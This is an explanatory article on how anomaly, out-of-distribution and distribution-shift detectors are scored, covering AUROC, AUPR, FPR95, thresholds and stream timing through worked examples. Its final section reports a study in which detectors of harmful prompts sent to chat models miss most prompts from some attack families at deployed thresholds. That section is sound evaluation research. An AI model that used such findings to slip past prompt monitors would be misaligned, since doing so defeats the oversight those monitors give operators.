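# How detectors of anomalies, out-of-distribution inputs and distribution shift are scored

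## What do these detectors output, and what can be scored?

A machine-learning model's test accuracy indicates its later accuracy only while new data come from the same source as the training and test data. Anomaly detectors, out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors and shift detectors run alongside the model and raise an alarm when incoming data stop resembling the training data. An engineer can then withhold the model's prediction, pass the case to a person, or retrain the model. The engineer needs a metric to choose between detectors, and the literature contains many, partly because "detector" covers programs with quite different jobs.

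Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a food classifier to which users upload selfies. The classifier has no category for selfies, so without a detector it labels each one as some dish. For each photograph, it outputs one probability per dish. One of the earliest OOD detectors takes the largest of these probabilities and treats a low value as a warning. Subtracting the largest probability from one gives a *score*, where higher means more unusual. Suppose the top candidate for a bowl of noodles is ramen at 0.97, and the top candidate for a selfie is pancake at 0.41. The bowl then scores 0.03 and the selfie scores 0.59. The engineer picks a *threshold*, say 0.5, and the detector flags every photograph that scores above it.

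Other detectors use the same threshold step but compute the score from the distance between the new photograph and the training photographs, from an estimate of how dense the training data are around it, or from how badly a network trained to reproduce food photographs reproduces the new one.

### One photograph, a batch, a stream

Anomaly detection and OOD detection usually mean judging a single photograph. An input is in-distribution (ID), or normal, if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and OOD if it comes from any other. Yang and colleagues distinguish the two tasks by how they treat normal inputs. Anomaly detection treats them as a single class, whereas an OOD detector usually works alongside a classifier that must still tell the normal classes apart.

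Benchmark builders take one dataset as ID and another, with no classes in common, as OOD. The ground truth for each photograph is a yes or no that follows from the dataset it came from, so nobody has to inspect the photographs to label them. A standard pairing is CIFAR-10, small pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, against SVHN, photographs of house numbers. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the benchmark task is the same yes-or-no classification whether the OOD inputs come from a new class, a corruption of the data or a different domain. The unit of scoring is the input, so ten thousand test photographs make ten thousand cases. Because only origin counts, an OOD photograph that the detector lets through is a miss even if the classifier handles it well.

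Some changes alter the mixture of photographs while each one still looks ordinary. Suppose the food app becomes popular in a new country and desserts go from a tenth of the uploads to half. To notice this, a detector has to compare a batch of recent photographs with a reference batch. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) do this with a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two samples could have come from the same distribution. They first compress each image to a few numbers, such as the classifier's output probabilities, and then run the test. It yields a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed. The detector raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a significance level, 0.05 in their experiments. Lower p-values indicate more unusual batches, so one minus the p-value serves as the score.

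Distribution shift detectors judge a batch of inputs as a whole. A batch of a thousand photographs is one case, and the ground truth is whether the photographs, taken together, came from the reference distribution. Experimenters know the answer because they create the shift themselves, by adding noise to test images or deleting part of one class. They leave some batches unchanged to count false alarms. Rabanser and colleagues state that their method cannot decide whether any individual image is in or out of distribution. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) describes the same task in deployment, where the detector continually receives the most recent window of *k* inputs and gives one verdict on the window.

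With a stream, the moment of the change is itself part of the answer. In the set-up of Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, observations arrive one at a time from one distribution until some unknown time, the change-point, after which they come from another. The aim is to raise an alarm as soon as possible after the change-point without raising too many before it. The standard procedures keep a statistic up to date and raise the alarm the first time it crosses a threshold. The best-known one, CUSUM (for cumulative sum), updates its statistic *W* with each observation *x* like this:

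*W*(new) = max(0, *W*(old) + log[*f*₁(*x*) / *f*₀(*x*)])

Here *f*₀ is the probability density before the change and *f*₁ the density after it. Before the change the logarithm is negative on average, so *W* stays near zero; afterwards it is positive on average and *W* climbs. What comes out is an alarm time, and the ground truth is a time as well. (Locating changes in a finished record, with all the data at hand, is a separate problem that Xie and colleagues set aside.)

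### What can change

Ground truth also depends on which changes ought to set off an alarm, and here the vocabulary is a bit of a mess.

*Semantic shift* means that new classes appear, like the selfies among the food photos. *Covariate shift* means that the classes stay the same while the conditions change, as when people start photographing their food in dim light. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as independent axes: a vision system faces semantic shift when it encounters its first bicycle, covariate shift when it is first used at night, and both when its first bicycle appears at night.

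*Label shift* means that the proportions of the classes change while each class looks the same as before, as in the dessert example. Rabanser and colleagues write label shift as *q*(*x*, *y*) = *q*(*y*) *p*(*x*|*y*) and covariate shift as *q*(*x*, *y*) = *q*(*x*) *p*(*y*|*x*), where *x* is the input, *y* is its label, *p* is the old distribution and *q* is the new one. Yang and colleagues use "semantic (label) shift" differently, to mean the arrival of new classes.

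Distribution shift in a data stream is called *concept drift*. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) defines it as any change over time in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, whether sudden or gradual. The paper calls drift real when *p*(*y*|*x*) changes, so that the same photograph now deserves a different label (for example, because the app redefines "vegetarian"), and virtual when *p*(*x*) changes. Other authors use "concept drift" only for real drift and call virtual drift "data drift", as *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) notes. The distinction matters for scoring because a detector that receives only photographs, without labels, typically cannot detect real drift.

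Yang and colleagues would say that candlelit ramen should not set off an alarm for most classifiers, since people expect a classifier to recognize familiar classes under new conditions. But in high-risk work such as medical imaging, designers may want the model to refuse any input that deviates from its training data. The same alarm can therefore count as an error in one evaluation and a success in another.

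### Counting right and wrong alarms

Once the evaluators have decided what should raise an alarm, every yes-or-no decision has one of four outcomes. The *positive* case is the one to detect, so in the food app a selfie is a positive. The counts below come from a worked example in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), applied here to a thousand uploads.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
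|---|---|---|---|
| Selfie (positive) | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives | 100 |
| Food (normal) | 90 false positives | 810 true negatives | 900 |

The detector flags 80 of the 100 selfies, a *true-positive rate* (TPR) of 0.80. Flach's *ROC Analysis* (2016) also calls this sensitivity, and many papers call it recall. The detector also flags 90 of the 900 food photographs, a *false-positive rate* (FPR) of 0.10. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, here 80 out of 170, or 0.47. *Prevalence* is the share of positives among all cases, here 0.10. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, here 0.89. A detector that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 0.90, which is a good reason not to score detectors by accuracy.

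An FPR of 10% sounds tolerable, yet more than half of the alarms are false, simply because food photographs outnumber selfies nine to one. The relation, which *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) derives in equivalent form, is

precision = TPR × prevalence / [TPR × prevalence + FPR × (1 − prevalence)].

TPR and FPR are each computed from one row of the table, so they don't change when selfies become rarer. Precision uses both rows, so it depends on how common selfies are. With TPR at 0.80 and FPR at 0.10, precision is 0.889 when half of the uploads are selfies and 0.008 when one in a thousand is. In a benchmark, the prevalence is whatever ratio of test images the builder chose, so a precision measured there may not hold elsewhere.

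Some papers reverse the convention. Yang and colleagues describe anomaly detectors that output a confidence that the input is normal and raise an alarm when that confidence is low. With normal inputs as the positives, the table gives a TPR of 0.90 (810 of 900 food photographs accepted) and an FPR of 0.20 (20 of 100 selfies accepted). The detector and photographs are the same, so a reader comparing figures across papers has to check which class each paper treats as positive.

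Each batch adds one to a count in the table. Streams don't fit the table because, as Cerqueira and colleagues observe, a true negative has no clear meaning when there are endlessly many moments without drift. The FPR can't be computed without true negatives, so they count false alarms per unit of time instead, for example per thousand observations.

They also have to decide which alarms are right, because an alarm almost never coincides with the change. They use an acceptance window, which can open a little before the drift begins, to allow for warning signs, and closes a fixed number of observations after the drift is complete. An alarm inside the window is a true positive, and an alarm outside it is a false positive. Suppose an abrupt change comes at observation 10,000 and the window closes 500 observations later. Alarms at 9,700, 10,120 and 10,300 are then one false positive and two true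 positives, so precision is 2/3. Because precision counts alarms rather than changes, Cerqueira and colleagues add *episode recall*, the share of drift episodes with at least one alarm in the window. The example has only one change, so episode recall is 1/1 however many alarms follow the first correct one.

All of this requires knowing when the change happened, and with real data usually nobody does. Cerqueira and colleagues therefore shuffle a real data stream, to break up any drift already in it, and then inject a change at a random point. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) similarly introduces faults into runs of reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by acting in an environment, either in the recorded data or live. The detectors return a score for every time step, and the benchmark compares the scores after the fault with scores from fault-free runs at the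 same time steps. Because each step is scored, there are normal cases again and an FPR can be computed, though neighbouring steps of one run are hardly independent.

### Ranking, threshold placement and timing

Suppose three uploaded food photographs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and two uploaded selfies score 0.6 and 0.7. Every selfie outscores every food photograph, so the *ranking* is perfect whatever the threshold. AUROC, the area under the curve of TPR against FPR, measures only ranking.

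Whether the detector is useful to the app depends on its threshold. At 0.5 it flags exactly the two selfies. At 0.15 it also flags two of the three food photographs, and at 0.8 it flags nothing. Halving all five scores would preserve their order, but a threshold of 0.5 would then flag nothing. For the same reason, a score of 0.59 does not mean a 59% chance that the upload is a selfie; Baygin and colleagues treat the quality of probabilities as separate from the quality of a ranking. *Threshold placement* is therefore a separate task, which the engineer usually has to do on a calibration set of normal data held out for the purpose, without examples of what will eventually go wrong. Even FPR95, the FPR at the threshold that flags 95% of positives, uses the positives in the test data to set that threshold.

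*Timeliness* hardly matters for a single photograph, which the detector judges as soon as it is uploaded. For batches, it depends on batch size, and Bar-Shalom and colleagues ask how small a window can be and still reveal a shift. In a stream, detecting a change quickly matters as much as avoiding false alarms. Xie and colleagues simulate observations with a standard deviation of 1 whose mean moves from 0 to 0.1 after the 500th observation, a change too small to see in a plot of the data. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 raises its alarm 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would react sooner, but on this run it raises a false alarm at observation 112. The threshold therefore affects both the number of false alarms and the detection delay, which is the wait between a change and the first alarm after it.

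The reporting template by Mittag and colleagues has separate entries for these properties: discrimination without a threshold, decisions at a threshold, and delay. Cerqueira and colleagues give a practical reason to read such entries together. Their measure of detection time covers only the drifts that the detector found, so a detector that found only one change in ten, but found it immediately, would look very fast.

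## What do AUROC, AUPR and FPR95 measure?

Most papers on detecting individual OOD inputs report AUROC, FPR95 or both, often with AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. AUROC and AUPR summarize how well a detector performs across all thresholds. FPR95 is its false-positive rate at one threshold, although papers differ on what counts as a false positive.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the largest-probability detector from the food example. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and showing how to evaluate such detectors. They ruled out accuracy because it can favour a detector that never raises an alarm. They also wanted to avoid fixing a threshold,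 since the right one depends on how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one miss. AUROC avoids both problems, but they added AUPR as a second metric because they considered AUROC "not ideal" when positives and negatives have very different base rates, a claim that later authors have contested.

A year later, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, added the FPR at 95% TPR. Their detector, ODIN, rescales the classifier's outputs and perturbs each image slightly before taking the largest probability. With CIFAR-10 as ID and cropped images from another dataset, TinyImageNet, as OOD, ODIN raised the older detector's AUROC only from 95.3% to 99.1%, but it cut the FPR from 34.7% to 4.3%. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, say they report a metric of this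 kind because a single strict threshold allows clear comparisons among strong detectors.

The shared benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) adopted all three metrics, with AUROC as the main one, and its successor *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) kept them. They are still the standard. *STOOD-X methodology* (2025) uses AUROC and FPR95 and notes that the OpenOOD leaderboard reports AUROC. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, uses AUROC as its primary metric. *What Information Matters?* (Wang, Qiu and Huang, 2026) uses all three to score detectors of unusual nodes in networks such as citation graphs. Paplhám and colleagues (2026) call AUROC the standard metric for OOD detection.

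### AUROC by hand

Suppose the food app receives ten uploads, four of them selfies, and the detector scores them as in the table. Selfies are the positives. Each row shows the results when the threshold is just below that upload's score, so the detector flags that upload and every one above it.

| Score | Upload | Selfies flagged | Food flagged | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
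| 0.92 | selfie | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.85 | food | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.78 | selfie | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 0.66 | selfie | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| 0.51 | food | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 0.44 | selfie | 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.30 | food | 4 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 0.22 | food | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | food | 4 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
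| 0.06 | food | 4 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR. It starts in the bottom-left corner, with a threshold so high that nothing exceeds it, and the threshold then comes down past one upload at a time. Passing a selfie moves the curve up by 1/4, since there are four selfies. Passing a food photograph moves it right by 1/6. The area under this staircase consists of six columns, one per food photograph, each 1/6 wide. The column for the food photograph at 0.85 has height 1/4, because the detector has flagged one selfie by then. The column for the one at 0.51 has height 3/4, and the other four have height 1. So

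AUROC = (1/6) × (1/4 + 3/4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 5/6 ≈ 0.833.

The height of each column is also the share of selfies that outscore that food photograph. Averaging the heights therefore gives the probability that a randomly chosen selfie outscores a randomly chosen food photograph, and counting pairs gives the same number. There are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. The selfie at 0.92 wins all six of its pairs, the selfies at 0.78 and 0.66 win five each, and the selfie at 0.44 wins four. That makes 20 wins out of 24, or 0.833 again. For *m* positives with scores *s*ᵢ and *n* normal inputs with scores *t*ⱼ, the general formula is

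AUROC = (1/*mn*) Σᵢ Σⱼ ( **1**[*s*ᵢ > *t*ⱼ] + ½ · **1**[*s*ᵢ = *t*ⱼ] ),

where **1**[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The same reasoning works for continuous distributions. The FPR rises only as the threshold passes normal scores, so integrating the TPR over the FPR means averaging TPR(*t*) over the normal scores *t*, and TPR(*t*) is the probability that a positive scores above *t*. Ties count half because a threshold passes tied uploads together. The curve then moves diagonally and cuts the rectangle for that pair in half.

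AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when the scores look unreasonable. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. The AUROC for telling noise from digits was still 90%, because the classifier was usually even more confident about real digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel suggest a rough scale for AUROC, which they call debatable: above 90% is excellent, 80–90% good, 70–80% fair, 60–70% poor, and 50–60% a fail, with 50% equivalent to random guessing.

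A value of 100% may be impossible for any detector. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the best possible score for an input is the ratio of its OOD density to its ID density. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this score gives the highest TPR at every FPR, but it still puts some pairs in the wrong order where the two distributions overlap.

AUROC stays the same when the positive and negative classes are swapped, as long as the scores change sign too. A selfie looks more unusual than a food photograph exactly when the food photograph looks more normal than the selfie, so the probability that AUROC measures is the same. Papers differ on which class they treat as positive, and this choice can change AUPR and FPR95.

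### AUPR and its chance level

AUPR uses the same table but plots precision against recall (the TPR). Recall rises only when the threshold passes a selfie, so a common way to calculate the area, called average precision, is to average the precision in the four selfie rows:

AUPR = (1 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 2/3) / 4 ≈ 0.771.

Joining the points of the curve with straight lines gives 0.731 instead, so two programs can return different AUPRs for identical scores. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) showed that joining them this way is incorrect because precision does not change linearly with recall.

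With food as the positive class, the ranking runs from the bottom of the table upwards. The first four uploads are all food, one selfie ranks above the fifth food photograph, and three rank above the sixth. The average precision is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 5/6 + 6/9) / 6 ≈ 0.917. Liang and colleagues report both this version, which they call AUPR-In, and AUPR-Out, which takes OOD inputs as the positives. *OpenMIBOOD* combines the two in a harmonic mean, which would be 0.837 here. Other papers print a single column headed "AUPR". In *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) that column holds AUPR-Out, but the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes AUPR with ID inputs as the positives.

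An AUPR is hard to read without its chance level. A detector that assigns scores at random has an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the data, but its AUPR roughly equals the prevalence of the positive class. In the example that is 0.4 for AUPR-Out and 0.6 for AUPR-In. Hendrycks and Gimpel printed the chance level next to every value, which many later papers don't do. Three of their results, in percent, show why it helps:

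| ID data | OOD data | AUROC | AUPR-Out | Chance level of AUPR-Out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures | photographs of scenes | 95 | 97 | 67 |
| movie reviews | product reviews | 95 | 60 | 11 |
| news stories on 40 subjects | news stories on 12 other subjects | 95 | 60 | 7.2 |

The AUROC is the same in all three rows, so the drop from 97 to 60 must come largely from the makeup of the test sets, where two thirds of the inputs are OOD in the top row and about a tenth in the others. The makeup of a test set can also give a weak detector a high AUPR. In a test on words from newswire and weblogs, the detector had an AUPR-In of 88, but chance was 86 and the AUROC was 61.

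The results of Wang and colleagues include a recent example. ODIN, one of their baselines, performed close to chance on two datasets, with an AUROC of 49.7% on Pubmed and 51.7% on Coauthor. Its AUPR was 4.8% on Pubmed and 56.4% on Coauthor, so someone who saw only the AUPRs would conclude that ODIN works far better on Coauthor.

### Two quantities called FPR95

FPR95 is a simple metric, but the literature uses its name for two different error rates.

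The same detector and the same ten scores give a different FPR95 depending on which class is positive. If selfies are positive, the detector has to flag all four to reach 95%, so the threshold must drop below 0.44. Two of the six food photographs also score above that, which gives an FPR95 of 33%. If food is positive, as ID images are for Liang and colleagues, the detector has to accept all six food photographs to reach a TPR of at least 95%, so the threshold must rise to 0.85. Three of the four selfies score lower and pass as food, which gives an FPR95 of 75%.

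| | OOD as positive | ID as positive |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | flags 95% of OOD inputs | accepts 95% of ID inputs |
| FPR95 | share of ID inputs flagged | share of OOD inputs accepted |
| Error it counts | false alarms | missed OOD inputs |
| Ten uploads | 33% | 75% |

Both versions of FPR95 can be read off the ROC curve drawn with OOD inputs as positives. If OOD inputs are the positives, FPR95 is the curve's FPR where its TPR reaches 0.95. If ID inputs are the positives, FPR95 is one minus that same curve's TPR where its FPR reaches 0.05. These points lie at different ends of the curve, and neither value can be calculated from the other.

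The two versions are also sensitive to different weaknesses. Suppose the selfie at 0.44 had scored 0.10 because it looked a lot like a pancake. With selfies as positives, the FPR95 would rise from 33% to 83%, since the threshold would have to fall below the scores of five of the six food photographs. With food as the positive class, it would stay at 75%. The AUROC would fall from 0.833 to 0.708. In a large test set, a single odd selfie has no such effect, but a group that makes up more than 5% of the selfies can.

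Both conventions are common. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich define the metric as the probability that an ID example raises a false alarm when the detector catches a given percentage of anomalies. Yang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, also count ID samples mistaken for OOD. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) instead defines true and false positives and negatives with ID as positive, and *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) counts OOD samples mistaken for ID. The 2024 survey also counts OOD samples mistaken for ID but describes the result as a model's propensity for false alarms, even though a false positive under this convention is an OOD input that raises no alarm.

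Papers sometimes use both conventions in one paragraph. *OpenMIBOOD* makes OOD the positive class, then defines its metric as the FPR when 95% of the ID data is correctly classified. With OOD as the positive class, that FPR is always 5%, because the detector flags the other 5% of the ID data as OOD. The definition makes sense only if ID is the positive class.

Confusion over which class is positive can also spoil comparisons between methods. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues, 2021) treats OOD as positive and states that the work it compares against does too. But one of the methods it compares against is ODIN, whose own paper treats ID as positive. With CIFAR-10 as ID and Tiny ImageNet as OOD, the 2021 paper lists ODIN's published FPR95 of 25.5% beside 1.91% for its new method. The 25.5% is the share of Tiny ImageNet pictures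 that ODIN accepts as ID. By the 2021 paper's stated definition, the 1.91% is the share of CIFAR-10 pictures that the new method wrongly flags as OOD. Because the two figures measure different errors, they don't show that the new method makes thirteen times fewer errors. It may well still be better, since its AUROC is higher (99.45% against 92.1%) and AUROC doesn't depend on which class is positive.

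One practical advantage of the version with ID as positive is that an engineer can find its threshold from the calibration set alone, without the sample of OOD inputs that the other version needs. The 95% is a convention in both versions, and an app that can tolerate false alarms on only one photograph in a thousand would need a different operating point.

Liang and colleagues also report a *detection error*, which averages the two error rates at 95% TPR as if ID and OOD inputs were equally common:

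detection error = 0.5 × (1 − TPR) + 0.5 × FPR.

With the TPR fixed at 95%, detection error is 2.5% plus half of FPR95. An FPR95 of 34.7% therefore gives a detection error of 19.9%, and even a detector with an FPR95 of zero has a detection error of 2.5%. Detection error adds no information to FPR95 and makes differences between detectors look half as large.

### When positives are rare

A detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% would look excellent in most of the tables cited so far. Suppose it screens 100,000 uploads, of which 100 are selfies and the rest are food photographs. It flags 95 of the selfies and 5% of the 99,900 food photographs, which is 4,995. Of the 5,090 alarms, 95 are correct, so the precision is about 1.9%. A person checking the alarms would go through more than fifty food photographs for every selfie.

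| Share of selfies among uploads | Precision at TPR 95%, FPR 5% |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% |

If one upload in a thousand is a selfie, the detector would need an FPR of about 0.095% at the same TPR, roughly fifty times lower, for half of its alarms to be correct. AUROC doesn't reflect this because its formula doesn't include prevalence.

### Is AUPR better for imbalanced data?

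Examples like this one have led many authors to recommend AUPR over AUROC when positives are rare. Hendrycks and Gimpel wrote that AUPR "adjusts for" different base rates, and *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks* uses the same phrase. AUPR changes with the base rate, so the phrase is misleading in suggesting a correction. Thulasidasan and colleagues consider AUROC's insensitivity to class imbalance an advantage, and they omit AUPR because their test sets are balanced.

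If we replace each food photograph in the ten uploads with ten copies that have the same score, there are 60 food photographs and still four selfies. The AUROC stays at 0.833 and both versions of FPR95 do not change, but AUPR-Out falls from 0.771 to 0.391. The detector ranks selfies against food as well as before, but anyone who has to check its alarms is worse off because more of them are false.

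Davis and Goadrich showed that, for a fixed set of positives and negatives, each ROC curve corresponds to one precision-recall curve. If one detector's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere, so is its precision-recall curve, and vice versa. The detector with the best AUROC need not have the best AUPR, but the two measures can rank a pair of detectors in opposite orders only if the detectors' curves cross. Davis and Goadrich considered precision-recall curves more informative when the classes are very unequal in size.

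Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argued for this more directly in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They simulated classifiers on balanced data and then on data with ten negatives per positive, keeping the score distributions the same. The ROC plots did not change, but the precision-recall plots dropped. They concluded that an ROC plot on imbalanced data can easily mislead readers about how reliable a classifier's positive calls are. This conclusion is hard to dispute, and the 1.9% above is an example. But it concerns how well one detector will serve its users at a given prevalence, not which of two detectors is better.

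McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took up that comparison in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (AUPRC is another abbreviation for AUPR). They wrote both areas in terms of the FPR. Let *t* be the score of a randomly chosen positive, π the prevalence, and E the average over positives. Then

AUROC = 1 − E[ FPR(*t*) ]

AUPR = 1 − (1 − π) · E[ FPR(*t*) / (share of all inputs scoring at least *t*) ].

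The formulas for AUROC and AUPR differ in the factor (1 − π) and in the division. When the threshold is high, the detector flags few inputs, so the divisor is small and a false alarm near the top of the ranking lowers AUPR more than one further down. In AUROC, every wrongly ordered pair counts equally.

For example, in the ten-upload ranking, swapping the scores of the food photograph at 0.85 and the selfie at 0.78 puts one more pair in the right order. So does swapping the scores of the food photograph at 0.51 and the selfie at 0.44 instead.

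| Ranking | AUROC | AUPR-Out | FPR95, OOD as positive | FPR95, ID as positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.833 | 0.771 | 33% | 75% |
| Upper pair repaired | 0.875 | 0.854 | 33% | 50% |
| Lower pair repaired | 0.875 | 0.804 | 17% | 75% |

Both repairs raise AUROC by the same amount, but the upper one raises AUPR more than twice as much as the lower one. The classes here are nearly balanced, so AUPR gives more weight to the top of the ranking even when positives aren't rare. Whether that weighting is desirable depends on how the detector is used. A moderator who has time for only the two highest-scoring uploads should prefer the upper repair, after which both are selfies instead of one. The lower repair is better for an app that must catch every selfie, because it halves the false alarms. The two versions of FPR95 also rank the repairs differently.

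McDermott and colleagues also object that when positives are more common in one group than in another, tuning a model for AUPR can favour corrections in that group. For example, if users in one country upload many more selfies than users elsewhere, the detector might improve for that country first. McDermott and colleagues searched the literature for the claim that AUPR is superior under class imbalance, and found that papers often state it without evidence or cite works that do not support it.

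Saito and Rehmsmeier's result is compatible with McDermott and colleagues' result. A user facing rare positives needs to know the precision, but that doesn't mean AUPR is the right metric for choosing a detector. The second point matters more for OOD benchmarks, because the prevalence in the test set is usually arbitrary. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, the share of OOD inputs ranged from 4.5% to 80%, depending on the sizes of the paired datasets. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich fixed the ratio at one OOD input to five ID inputs, which at least makes AUPRs comparable within their paper, but a food app may receive one selfie in a thousand uploads. An engineer who can estimate the real prevalence learns more by using it to calculate precision from the TPR and FPR at the intended threshold. When positives are that rare, the relevant part of the ROC curve is near its left edge, where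 the FPR is far below 5%, and a high AUROC does not guarantee a good TPR there.

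## Why can a detector with a high AUROC fail at its threshold?

AUROC averages a detector's performance over every possible threshold, but an engineer can use only one. Two detectors with the same AUROC can therefore behave very differently once the engineer sets a threshold.

Suppose both detectors give food photographs normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Selfie scores are also normally distributed, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 under detector A, and mean 4.47 and standard deviation 3 under detector B. Most selfies score far above the food photographs under B, but the wide spread puts about 7% of them below the average food photograph, compared with 2% under A.

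With normal distributions, AUROC has a simple formula. If selfies have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the difference between a random selfie's score and a random food photograph's score is also normal, with mean μ and variance 1 + σ². AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

AUROC = Φ( μ / √(1 + σ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This gives Φ(2/√2) = 0.92 for A and Φ(4.47/√10) = 0.92 for B.

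| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| TPR at 5% FPR | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| FPR95, selfies as positive | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| FPR95, food as positive | 0.36 | 0.17 |

If 100 of 10,000 uploads are selfies, either detector raises 99 false alarms at an FPR of 1%, but A catches 37 selfies and B catches 76. If the app has to catch 95 of the selfies, A raises about 3,600 false alarms and B about 6,700. Which detector is better depends on whether the engineer needs few false alarms or few missed selfies. The two versions of FPR95 also rank the detectors in opposite orders, so a paper's choice of positive class could determine which one looks better.

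### Why the ROC curves cross

At threshold *t*, both detectors have an FPR of 1 − Φ(*t*) and a TPR of Φ((μ − *t*)/σ). The TPRs are equal when 2 − *t* = (4.47 − *t*)/3, which gives *t* = 0.765. The two ROC curves cross there, at an FPR of 22% and a TPR of 89%. B has the higher TPR at FPRs below 22%, and A has the higher TPR at FPRs above it.

Any two different ROC curves with the same area must cross, because otherwise one would lie above the other and enclose more area. Here they cross because of the spread in B's selfie scores. B can catch its highest-scoring selfies with almost no false alarms, but to catch its lowest-scoring ones, the threshold has to fall below the scores of most of the food. Beyond an FPR of about 99%, B's curve runs below the diagonal, which is worse than flagging uploads at random. *Using theoretical ROC curves for analysing machine learning binary classifiers* (2019)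 calls such dips near an FPR of 0 or 1 quite common in practice.

The gap between AUROC and TPR can be much larger than it is for A. AUROC equals one minus the average share of normal inputs that outscore a positive. If every selfie had the same score and 5% of the food photographs scored higher, AUROC would be 0.95, but the detector would catch no selfies at any FPR below 5%. Similarly, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 can miss every positive at any FPR below 1%.

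### A detector of harmful prompts

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) found something close to this extreme case among detectors that flag harmful prompts sent to a language model. The study tested four detectors that compute their scores from the model's internal signals as it processes a prompt, and one that uses only the text. It used four small open chat models from 2023 and 2024 and twelve families of attack prompts, which are the positives here. Most of the analysis concerns one detector, called MTK.

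Each threshold was the 95th percentile of the scores of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On other Dolly prompts, MTK's false positive rate was close to the intended 5%. On prompts that real users had sent to a chatbot, it was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chat model. On another collection of real prompts, the false positive rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model.

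A sample of 200 is small, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance would rarely push the FPR above about 9%, and most combinations exceeded that. When they set the MTK threshold on equally small samples of real prompts, the FPR was lower. The threshold set on Dolly prompts gave a higher FPR partly because MTK compares each prompt with a bank of reference prompts, and the harmless half of that bank includes other Dolly prompts. Dolly prompts therefore score lower than real users' prompts, which makes the threshold too low for real traffic.

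The low threshold also makes detection look better than it is. On the chat model Llama-2, MTK with the Dolly threshold caught 96.5% of attack prompts, averaged over attack families, but its FPR on real prompts was 23.6%. With a threshold set on real prompts, the FPR was 5.4% and the average detection rate fell to 57.0%. AUROC does not depend on the choice of threshold, so it does not show this tradeoff.

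Families also differ widely around the average of 57.0%. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for one family but a TPR of only 0.114. On Llama-3, it had an AUROC of 0.918 and a TPR of 0.002 for the same family. Other detectors had similar gaps. Of the 16 combinations of internal-signal detector and chat model, 11 had at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.85 and a TPR below 0.20.

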